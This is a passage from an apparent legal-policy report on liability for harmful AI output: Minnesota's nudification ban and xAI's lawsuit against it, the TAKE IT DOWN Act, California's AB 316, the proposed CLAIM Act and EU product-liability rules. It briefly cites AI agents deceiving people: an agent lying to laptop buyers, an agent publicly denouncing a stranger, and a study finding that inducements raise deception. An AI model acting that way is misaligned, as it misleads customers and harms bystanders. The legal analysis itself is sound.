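Unlike the bribery video or the laptop agent's lies, a nudified picture is usually what somebody asked for. In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had known and trusted had made fake pornography of them and dozens of others. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account.

He intended to make the images but may not have intended to deceive anyone. Someone who makes such a picture for his own gratification, or to humiliate a classmate, knows it is fake and may not care whether anyone else believes it. A rule like the one in Texas might therefore not cover him.

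HF 1606 applies to providers, not users. One provider, xAI, prohibits nudification in its terms and penalises users who attempt it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the state's reasons for targeting providers. More than half of victims don't know who made the images, and a culprit may be outside the state's jurisdiction. The tools are also quick. One woman testified that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a pornographic fake before the next lesson.

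The state's election deepfake law spares a company that is indifferent to what its users want, as X Corp. was. HF 1606 does not.

### The federal law: knowing publication, then a duty to remove

Congress had already targeted the same images with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, but that act focused on publication. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person would find indistinguishable from an authentic one. Like Minnesota's definition, this one depends on how the image looks, not why anyone made it.

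The offence contains the mental element, since a person must "knowingly publish" the forgery online. If the person depicted is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the adult did not consent, that they had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Finally, the publisher must have intended harm or the publication must have caused it, so the publisher's motive is irrelevant if the publication caused harm.

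Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This duty applies even if the platform did nothing wrong before the request.

| | Federal offence | Federal removal duty | Minnesota's HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Whoever publishes the image | Platforms that host users' content | Whoever owns or controls the tool |
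| What triggers liability | Publication | Failure to act on a valid request | Use of the tool to make the image |
| State of mind | Knowing publication | None for the duty, though it begins only with notice | None |
| Is consent a defence? | Yes | The request must state that there was no consent | No |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor | Civil penalties sought by the FTC | $500,000 per use, plus damages to the person depicted |

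The federal removal duty would work well for content that nobody intended. If an AI agent posted a forgery without being asked, there would be no offence, because no person would have knowingly published it. But the person depicted could still have the platform remove it, and after the request the platform could not claim it didn't know about the forgery.

The federal act does much less about images that are never shared, and shared images can spread widely in the 48 hours it allows for removal. Minnesota's lawyers argue that the injury to dignity occurs when the software makes the image, and compare rules on publication to putting out buckets instead of stopping the leak. The US Justice Department told the court in August that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law, but took no side on whether the judge should block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing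 xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

The argument about dignity fits awkwardly with Minnesota's definition. If the harm occurs at creation, before anyone else has seen the image, it is hard to see why it should matter whether a reasonable person would believe the image is real. The election deepfake law uses almost the same phrase, and the Eighth Circuit held in *Kohls v. Ellison* that a "parody" label put a video outside that law. A provider might therefore label every picture "AI-generated" and argue that nobody would now believe the body was real, though the label would not make the woman in the picture any less humiliated. The state could reply that "so realistic" describes the picture, not its caption.

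### Nudity that the user did not ask for

The 2025 test in which xAI's Grok Imagine undressed Taylor Swift is an exception to the usual pattern. The tester got still pictures of a clothed Swift, then had the tool animate one using the "spicy" preset. An ordinary user who did the same might have expected something suggestive, but not a celebrity taking her clothes off.

A rule that depends on the user's intent, or on the provider knowing about the particular video, would not cover this case. HF 1606 requires neither, but its wording may not fit. It compares the result with an "original unaltered image or video", and Grok had started from a picture it generated itself, so xAI could argue that there was no original. xAI could also argue that it did not nudify anything "on behalf of" a user who had not asked for nudity. A court might well reject both arguments, since the definition covers images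 that software has "generated" as well as altered, and since xAI supplied a preset whose name invites this kind of result. But legislators were plainly thinking of someone who uploads a photograph, not of software that produces nudity its user did not request.

HF 1606 does not apply to the bribery video because the video shows no intimate part. If the campaign's agent had instead faked a clip of the rival half-undressed in a hotel room, the company that supplied the video generator would be the obvious defendant. The campaign, which would be the first target under most of the other laws, probably would not be liable under this act because it used the generator but did not own or control it.

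### *X.AI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, alleging that the law violates the First Amendment. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, which would have blocked enforcement at once. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gives delay as the reason. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and filed its motion three days before the law was due to take effect, which suggested that it faced no immediate harm.

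On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. He held that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). MPR News' *judge lets minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xai objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case.

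The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. In February the same court had refused to help a challenger to the election law who waited more than sixteen months, so the judges may have thought that three months was not too long to wait. They may also have thought that xAI was likely to win.

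No ruling appears to have followed. The appeal was still pending in early November, when Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that it might soon clarify some of the limits on regulating AI. In July he had expected clear guidance to take several years. That earlier estimate may prove more accurate, because xAI is appealing a decision about delay and harm, and the Eighth Circuit could decide the appeal on those grounds without ruling on fault.

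### Why speech laws usually require a guilty mind

If the court does reach that question, xAI's best precedent is *Smith v. California* (1959). Eleazar Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller, was sentenced to jail because his shop stocked an obscene book, under a city ordinance that applied even if he didn't know what was in it. The US Supreme Court reversed his conviction, although obscenity has no First Amendment protection. It reasoned that a bookseller who could go to jail for a book he hadn't read would stock only the books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones.

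An AI company faces a similar choice. Suppose Minnesotans edited a million pictures a year with Grok, and its filter missed one forbidden image per 100,000 edits. Those ten misses could cost xAI up to $5 million, however careful it had been. A judge might set a much lower figure, but the company would be wise to block anything resembling bare skin, including holiday photos and medical illustrations.

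The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Court set the conviction aside and held that the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning that he was aware people could take his words as threats and sent them anyway. Threats are unprotected too, but people who fear misjudging the line may keep quiet about things they have every right to say, and requiring recklessness gives them some room for error.

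*Counterman* raises a problem for any speech law based on effects, because the Court accepted the reasonable-person test as a definition of a threat but not as a sufficient basis for punishment. Minnesota's law uses the test to define the content it covers and requires no culpable mental state for liability.

The minimum fault that the Constitution requires varies with the kind of speech and, in libel law, with the kind of plaintiff. In obscenity cases, prosecutors must prove that a seller knew the character of the material, but not that the seller knew it was illegal. Neither *Smith* nor *Counterman* sets a minimum for AI-generated images, and *Smith* expressly left open how much fault a state must prove.

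HF 1606 is a civil law, whereas both men faced prison, but that difference may help Minnesota only a little. The Court applied the First Amendment to civil damages in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, partly because a large award can frighten a publisher more than a criminal fine. Copyright law is a better example for the state, since even a newspaper or a film-maker can infringe without intent, and courts have not held that such liability violates the First Amendment. But copyright law has protections for speech, such as fair use, while HF 1606's only exception is for human skill, with none for consent, news or art.

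Smith also differed from xAI in that he sold books other people had written. A publisher or author normally knows what a work contains, so the law seldom has to deal with one who doesn't. An image generator creates the picture, but nobody at the company sees it. The company's software can, however, inspect every picture before releasing it, which no bookseller could do with his stock.

### Minnesota's answer: a tool, and a company that knew

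Minnesota mainly argues that none of this applies because the law regulates a product, not speech. xAI calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and describes its output as images "that users create". The state argues that any free speech involved therefore belongs to the users, and that a legislature may require a company to remove a dangerous feature from its product. It cites decisions that treated code for 3D-printed guns and for breaking digital locks as functional. Strict liability for dangerous products is familiar and rarely raises a First Amendment problem.

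The state argues convincingly that xAI can switch the feature off selectively, since the company's own evidence shows this. Its claim that the law has nothing to do with content is less convincing, because a provider can find out whether its software has broken the law only by looking at what the picture shows. For example, the law allows Grok to add a hat to a picture of a senator but not to show the senator's bare thigh. The state replies that nudity is not inherently expressive, but it relies mainly on cases about nude dancing, and a picture of a real person is much closer to ordinary speech than nude dancing is.

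Treating the user as the speaker may also create a problfor Minnesota under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' content, which HF 1606 expressly leaves unchanged. If the pictures are the users' own, xAI looks more like the kind of intermediary that Section 230 protects. xAI probably loses that protection if it makes the pictures itself, but it then has a better claim to free-speech rights of its own.

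The memorandum addresses the missing mental state by relying on what xAI knew. xAI itself reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that there had been 244 arrests. The state concludes that xAI cannot "play the proverbial ostrich" about what its technology makes possible.

This is a strong case against xAI but a weaker defence of the law. The state would not have to prove any of it to collect a penalty, and a start-up that had never received a complaint would face the same maximum penalty. In *Smith* the Court reversed the conviction because the ordinance did not require knowledge, without deciding whether Smith had known what was in the book. Minnesota's best reply is that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it against the company, so xAI must show that the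 unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A state may certainly ban many of the images, especially those of children.

The figures also support a practical argument for strict liability. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it, so a company that searches harder will report more. If liability depended on knowledge, those reports would be evidence against the company, and it would be better off not searching. Liability under HF 1606 does not depend on knowledge, so a company gains no advantage by not searching.

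Several of the precedents the state cites, however, involved laws that required a guilty mind. The state cites *New York v. Ferber* (1982) for the rule that child pornography is unprotected, but the Supreme Court also said in that case that criminal liability requires "some element of scienter". In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's revenge-porn law, which required intentional dissemination and at least negligence about the lack of consent. *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), which looks similar to this case, let copyright owners sue the makers of file-sharing software because the makers had distributed it with the object of promoting infringement.

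### Kosseff's view, and the question of whose rights

Kosseff thinks xAI has strong arguments. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he called the law "basically strict liability", because a provider can owe the penalty even if it did not know about the image or had tried to prevent it. He also criticized the law's breadth, since it covers the inner thigh, applies to satire of public officials, and makes no exception for people who consent to images of themselves. He thinks the last point is probably the most important, because it separates HF 1606 from most laws on intimate images.

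The state answers some of these objections. It says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and that satire is outside the definition because no reasonable person would take it as fact. But people believe satire more often than the state assumes, as the judge in the Hawaii election case observed. On xAI's example of a politician as a shirtless strongman, the state also says that a satirist could make the picture in Photoshop instead, but the satirist would not need an alternative if the definition already excluded satire.

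Kosseff argues that Minnesota is nevertheless in a better position than California was when it lost its election deepfake law, because intimate fakes are further from political speech. He also thinks courts have yet to settle whether the rights at stake belong to the company, the user who types the prompt, or the people who see the result. Viewers could have rights here because the First Amendment protects receiving information as well as expressing it. He expects a combination of the three. The state denies that xAI can rely on its users' rights at all, because the company bans and sues the users who want these pictures.

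Not all critics of Musk support the ban. Techdirt disparages the plaintiff but approves of the lawsuit in the title of *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026).

### Reckless about what?

If the Eighth Circuit decides that a provider must have been at least reckless, it will also have to decide what the provider must have been reckless about. A prosecutor would have the same difficulty with the bribery video, and a buyer would have it with the laptop shop.

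If the law required recklessness about a particular image, almost every provider would escape liability, because tools such as Grok deliver images in seconds and no employee sees them. xAI's knowledge of thousands of earlier images would not show that anyone had disregarded a risk about this one. If recklessness instead meant offering a tool despite knowing that it regularly produces nudified images, xAI would have great difficulty denying it. A careful new provider would be protected until it received its first complaints.

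The second version seems more sensible for software that produces images automatically, and it has some support from the test in *Counterman*, which is whether a person consciously disregarded a substantial risk. But the defendant in that case had chosen every word he sent. Applied to a general-purpose tool, the second version might make a provider reckless merely for knowing that no filter is perfect, which is close to strict liability. A legislature could avoid this by making a provider liable only if it knows of the misuse and has not taken reasonable precautions. Minnesota would then have to prove what those precautions were, which HF 1606 does not require.

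### What xAI changed in Grok

Public and regulatory pressure had some effect before Minnesota acted. A study that campaigners submitted to the legislature estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days after xAI launched an editing feature on X, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. HF 1606 covers a narrower category than "sexualised" images. In January 2026, X announced limits on editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and said it would block such images where they were illegal.

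The Minnesota law seems to have led to a further change to Grok in the state, made before the September ruling (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). xAI told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified images, and it has begun suing users who it says evade them (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*).

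A supporter of the law would say it deterred xAI. For a month, between the effective date and the ruling, any use could cost xAI half a million dollars, and the company changed its product without anyone having to prove what it knew. The state also argued that any financial harm to xAI must be minor if the company can simply adjust the tool.

The same change might equally be the over-blocking that worried the Court in *Smith*. In its filings, xAI calls the function an "image-editing feature" and lists innocent uses of Grok Imagine, such as restoring family photographs and making colouring pages. HF 1606 prohibits neither. If xAI responded by refusing only requests to undress people, Minnesotans lost little that the First Amendment protects. If it switched off editing for pictures of people generally, they also lost the ability to restore family photographs. Kosseff summarizes xAI's position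 as being that there is no business case for offering the technology in the state at all. A court could measure the over-blocking by counting the lawful edits that Grok began to refuse in Minnesota after 1 August but continued to make in Wisconsin.

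## California's bar on blaming the AI, and proposals for strict developer liability

Minnesota removed fault from the law for one kind of image, while California has made a smaller change that applies to nearly all AI. Since 1 January 2026, a company sued over harm from its AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI acted on its own. The person suing must still prove everything the claim required before, including intent to deceive in a fraud case. Some proposals in Congress would go much further and make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Whether these proposals would help victims of unintended deception depends largely on whether lost money and a damaged reputation count as harm.

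### What AB 316 took away

AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, became the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers developers, deployers, users and firms that adapt somebody else's model. The definition of AI is broad enough to include search engines, social media algorithms and the most advanced models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill. Because the section concerns harm to a plaintiff, it applies in civil cases and would not help a prosecutor.

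The committee thought that no defendant in California had used the excuse and that it would probably fail. Its main example was Air Canada. Like many news reports, the committee took the airline's argument to be that the chatbot was responsible for itself. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, gives a more serious reason for the bill, citing cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

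TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered in *AB 316* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims and that defendants could still present rebuttal evidence. Senators wrote much of this into the bill on 2 September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). A defendant may now raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The opponents had asked for almost exactly these three things, but both groups still opposed the bill that day.

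The concession on foreseeability is large, because a competent lawyer can often turn the argument that an AI acted alone into the argument that its actions were unforeseeable. In May, the Assembly committee had quoted an explanation that defendants might make the second argument and that the bill was meant to "foreclose" it, but the final text allows it. If the owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh lived in California, the owner could not tell a court that the agent was responsible because it had acted alone, but could argue that nobody would expect an agent that fixes bugs to denounce a stranger.

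The words "person or entity" may matter more in practice, because they probably prevent a jury from assigning a share of the fault to the agent. The jury can still divide fault between the agent's owner and the model's developer. In California, a careless defendant pays for non-economic harm, including injury to reputation, only in proportion to their own share of the fault. Any share assigned to an agent with no money would therefore reduce the victim's compensation.

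### A plaintiff who has to prove intent

If the laptop buyers sue the shop in California for intentional deceit, they must prove that it wilfully deceived them, intending them to act on the falsehood. AB 316 prevents the shop from pleading that its agent lied autonomously, but the shop can still deny that anyone there knew what the agent was telling people. AB 316 doesn't block this denial, because it disputes an element the buyers have to prove rather than offering an excuse. Without evidence that an employee was dishonest, the buyers lose even with AB 316 in force.

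The words "may not assert" probably don't stop a defendant from citing an AI's autonomy to show that the defendant lacked intent. The Senate Judiciary Committee plainly expected defendants to be able to contest every element, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases. A lawyer could still argue that the words bar such evidence, because the exceptions mention affirmative defences and other people's fault but not evidence that the defendant lacked intent. If the judge agreed and excluded the explanation that the agent had made up the claim about the batteries by itself, the jury might infer that the shop had wanted it to. The shop could still deny knowledge without mentioning the agent's autonomy.

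The Assembly committee asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, would apply when an AI system causes the harm. It cited Ayres and Balkin's article on agents without intentions, but left the question for a later legislature.

The section is more useful to plaintiffs who do not need to prove intent. In California, a person can also be liable for stating something untrue as a fact without reasonable grounds for believing it. The buyers could bring that claim instead. The shop could not disown the agent's statement, and the dispute would be over whether it had any reasonable grounds for calling the batteries new when its own stock records listed them as used.

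### Utah's consumer rule and a Beijing user's duty to check

Utah adopted a similar rule in 2024. A business that violates a consumer law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Utah's rule is narrower than California's because it covers only generative AI and certain statutes, but both a state regulator and a private plaintiff can rely on it.

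Utah's bar on blaming the AI also leaves intent requirements in place. The state's Consumer Sales Practices Act treats describing used goods as new as a deceptive practice only if the seller does it knowingly or intentionally. A laptop shop in Salt Lake City could not blame its AI agent for such a description, but it could still deny that it had acted knowingly. A bar on blaming the AI achieves most under a statute such as the FTC Act, which does not require intent for deception, but blaming the AI would probably have failed there anyway.

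A court in Beijing has gone further by specifying the care users must take. In March 2026 it ruled against an internet user who had made AI-generated videos about a dead livestreaming host, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). The videos falsely claimed that the host had depended on pills and alcohol and had been under pressure to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation. The court held that users must verify AI-generated content before publishing it, and ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation. The user had also cited no sources and had left off the AI label that Chinese regulations have required since September 2025.

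This looks like a negligence standard, since the user's fault lay in failing to check. The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, rejected the use of AI as an excuse, as California does, but a plaintiff in Beijing can also point to a duty to check. A person had posted these videos, so the case did not test what happens when software publishes by itself. A duty to verify before publication would in effect have required the campaign in the bribery video example to approve each post, so the campaign would have breached it by letting the agent post unsupervised.

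### The CLAIM Act

Under all of these rules, the plaintiff must prove at least carelessness unless the underlying law already imposes strict liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to remove that burden in claims against developers. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so the draft has no legal force and its terms may change.

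Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, explains that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Shambaugh is a third party because he had no contract with any AI company and never chose to deal with the agent. Under a rule like this, he would not have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which was one of the hardest parts of his negligence claim. He would still have to find out which developer's model wrote the post.

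Another proposal in Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is still a form of negligence standard. The proposal would not cover an agent that lies to a customer without breaking into a computer.

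### Would lost money or a bad name count as harm?

The CLAIM Act would matter for deception only if its definition of harm covered financial loss, which is what deception usually causes. Courts have mostly reserved strict liability for physical injury and property damage. The laptop buyers only paid too much. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and judges have been wary of compensating it even when the defendant was careless. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let a lender sue accountants for a negligent audit, fearing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That case also involved a false statement, and a popular chatbot can repeat one to far more people than an audit reaches.

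If Congress followed this tradition, a buyer could recover for burns if the agent said a swollen battery was safe and it then caught fire. A buyer whose only complaint was paying for a new battery and getting an old one could not recover, and Shambaugh probably couldn't either.

Congress could decide otherwise. According to an analysis on Mondaq, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, from March 2026, would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harms including financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish. Those harms would cover both the buyers and Shambaugh. For reputational injury, however, strict liability would conflict with *Gertz*, which requires some fault in libel cases about matters of public interest. A court would have to read a fault requirement into that part of the act or strike it down.

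Other proposals impose a weaker form of strict liability, because the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would allow claims for design defects, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. A developer that had taken all possible care could still be liable for a defective product. But one way to prove a design defect is to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which in practice is close to showing negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, in addition to existing claims such as negligence. It supports the bill partly by arguing that these models could cause a catastrophe on a mass scale.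 The institute's companion model bill on product liability includes a version of AB 316 that would bar a company from defending itself by claiming that its model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intent.

The European Union has already adopted strict liability for defective AI products. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the AI's autonomy is no defence there either.

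But the directive compensates only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data not used for work. The preamble excludes pure economic loss. A laptop buyer in Lyon could not use the directive to recover the price of a battery, and the rival candidate could not use it to recover for a ruined reputation. If the bribery video made the rival clinically depressed, the directive would cover that type of harm, but the rival would still have to show that the video generator was defective.

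Product liability also may not cover an agent's false statements. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader injured her foot. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the meaning of "product". A developer could argue that its agent's answers are information, like the column. The agent is probably better seen as software that malfunctioned, since its buyer pays for its ability to produce correct answers, but a court will have to decide.

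The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but has since withdrawn it. The directive would have still required fault, but made fault and causation easier to prove. It would have applied to whatever kinds of damage each country's law recognises, so it could have helped some people who had lost only money. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

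### Negligence and strict liability with the same agent

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. An example with invented numbers shows why the answer matters.

A developer sells a customer-service agent to online shops. Without precautions, the agent's false claims cost buyers $10 million a year. For $1 million, the developer can add software that checks each claim against the shop's records, which cuts the losses to $4 million. For another $3 million, it can pay people to review disputed refunds, which cuts them to $2 million. In this example, buyers always collect what they are legally owed, and a negligent developer must pay for all the losses.

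| Precautions ($ million a year) | Cost of precautions | Buyers' losses | Total cost | Developer pays under negligence | Developer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Automatic checks | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Checks and human reviewers | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The checks cost $1 million and prevent $6 million of losses, while the reviewers cost $3 million and prevent only $2 million. A court applying negligence would therefore expect the developer to use the checks but not the reviewers. The developer chooses the checks alone under both rules because that is its cheapest option, so in this simple version strict liability doesn't make the agent any more honest.

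Strict liability does change who bears the remaining $4 million loss. Under negligence, it falls on the buyers who were misled, although they did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, the developer pays it and charges the shops more. The shops then raise their prices, which spreads the loss across all buyers instead of leaving it with the few who were misled.

Negligence and strict liability create different incentives when a court cannot see a precaution. Suppose the developer's engineers know that a $1 million change to the model's training would halve the remaining losses. No buyer's lawyer has heard of it, so no court would require it. A developer that already runs the checks would gain nothing by paying for the change under negligence, but under strict liability it would spend $1 million to save $2 million. This matters for AI agents because much of what determines whether they deceive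 people happens in training, which only the developer can see.

Strict liability also affects whether the developer sells the agent. If the agent brings in $3 million before these costs, the developer makes $2 million under negligence and loses $2 million under strict liability. Withdrawing the agent is the right result if its total value to everyone is $3 million, since it costs $5 million in precautions and losses. But the shops may save another $4 million that the developer cannot charge them for. The agent would then be worth $7 million, and strict liability would remove a useful product from the market.

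The least realistic assumption is that buyers always collect, because few people sue over a $40 battery. If buyers recovered only one dollar in twenty of what they were owed, skipping the checks would cost the developer $500,000 under either rule, half the price of the checks. For small losses spread over many people, the availability of class actions or an active consumer regulator may therefore matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

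### Weil's argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's conduct, is a leading advocate of using liability to govern AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core problem that companies building advanced AI create risks for other people. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he adds that liability can adapt to new technology without new legislation, and that its cost to a company rises with the danger the company creates.

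Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules because he thought that differing liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disagrees with him. A small company whose agent rarely misleads anyone would owe little under strict liability, which partly answers Frazier's concern, though the company might still struggle with the cost of defending a single lawsuit.

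By October 2026 the idea had unusual political support. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products, and favour using existing law. Eastland found few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, and Weil (2026) doubts that existing law is enough, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

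The best reason for strict liability for unintended deception is that, as in the example, the precaution a developer should have taken may be hidden from the plaintiff. Someone outside an AI company cannot easily show how it should have trained its model, and Walters failed to show this in his case against OpenAI. But strict liability makes a developer pay only for harm that somebody can sue over and a court can value. The rival in the bribery video might recover damages for a harmed reputation, but the voters who chose the wrong mayor because of the video would have no claim, so the developer would pay nothing for the harm to them.

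### Users, open models and insurers

Like the bookseller in *Smith*, a developer that has to pay for every false accusation may become too cautious, for example by making its model refuse to discuss named people at all. The developer would hardly notice the loss, because it earns little from any one answer, but its readers would miss those answers, just as the shops in the example lose savings that the developer could not charge for. This is a stronger objection than the one Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made to AB 316, that uncertainty would discourage investment. It is hard to see why AB 316 would do that, since it creates no new claims.

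Developers also object to paying for what their customers do. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. That is reasonable when a swindler orders fake testimonials, but "misuse" is the wrong word when the user asked for something lawful and the deception was unintended. Cases are harder when a lawful instruction makes deception more likely. In Xu and colleagues' workplace tests, adding an inducement nearly tripled the rate of deception in long workflows. The shop, not the developer, decides whether to press its agent to avoid refunds, and it would have less reason to write its instructions carefully if the developer paid for everything.

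Joint liability could preserve some of that incentive. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, a victim could collect from any company involved, and the companies would then divide the cost according to their contributions to the harm. The proposal would also prevent developers of the most powerful models from passing their share to other businesses by contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* acknowledges the force of the opposite worry, that without developer liability the risks would fall on individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise.

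Any rule that targets developers is difficult to apply to open-weight models, because developers can't control downloaded copies or charge for them. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes putting liability on whoever runs the model instead, including someone who runs one at home. That would cover the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh. But the owner is anonymous and may have little money, and a developer that released a carelessly trained model would pay nothing. Ramakrishnan discusses open-source release and a company's internal use of its own model as limits on the scope of product liability. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from internal use, so a rule that covered only products on sale might not have applied.

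Strict liability works best when companies can insure against it. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time, as with a thousand delivery vans that are unlikely to all crash on the same day. But an update to an AI model may cause a thousand shops that use it to start giving customers the same false information at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The Senate Rules Committee says even AB 316 might raise premiums for state and local agencies that use AI. A large developer could pay claims from its own funds, but a start-up without insurance might have to close after its first serious case, leaving its remaining victims unpaid.

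Some proposals would instead protect companies from liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that grants immunity in exchange for outside audits and transparency, in the hope that companies will be more open about their systems' faults if they have less to fear from lawsuits. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have created a presumption against liability for models certified by private organisations designated by the state's attorney general. Plaintiffs could have rebutted the presumption, but someone misled by a certified agent would have started in a worse position than under ordinary negligence law, which has no such presumption.

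## Two scholarly answers: judge the company objectively, or find intent in the AI's conduct

Under strict liability, a court would not have to find intent, but fraud law and many deepfake laws require it, and legislators are unlikely to rewrite them all. Legal scholars have proposed two ways to apply such laws when an AI agent has misled people by itself. One is to ask whether the people behind the agent acted reasonably, instead of looking for intent. The other is to find intent in what the agent did and assign it to a person or company.

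### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin, who favour the first approach, worry that a law based on intent may give immunity to anyone who acts through software that has no intentions. They compare an AI program to an agent working for a human principal, and think that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The principal may be responsible for what the program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering other people a program that creates foreseeable risks.

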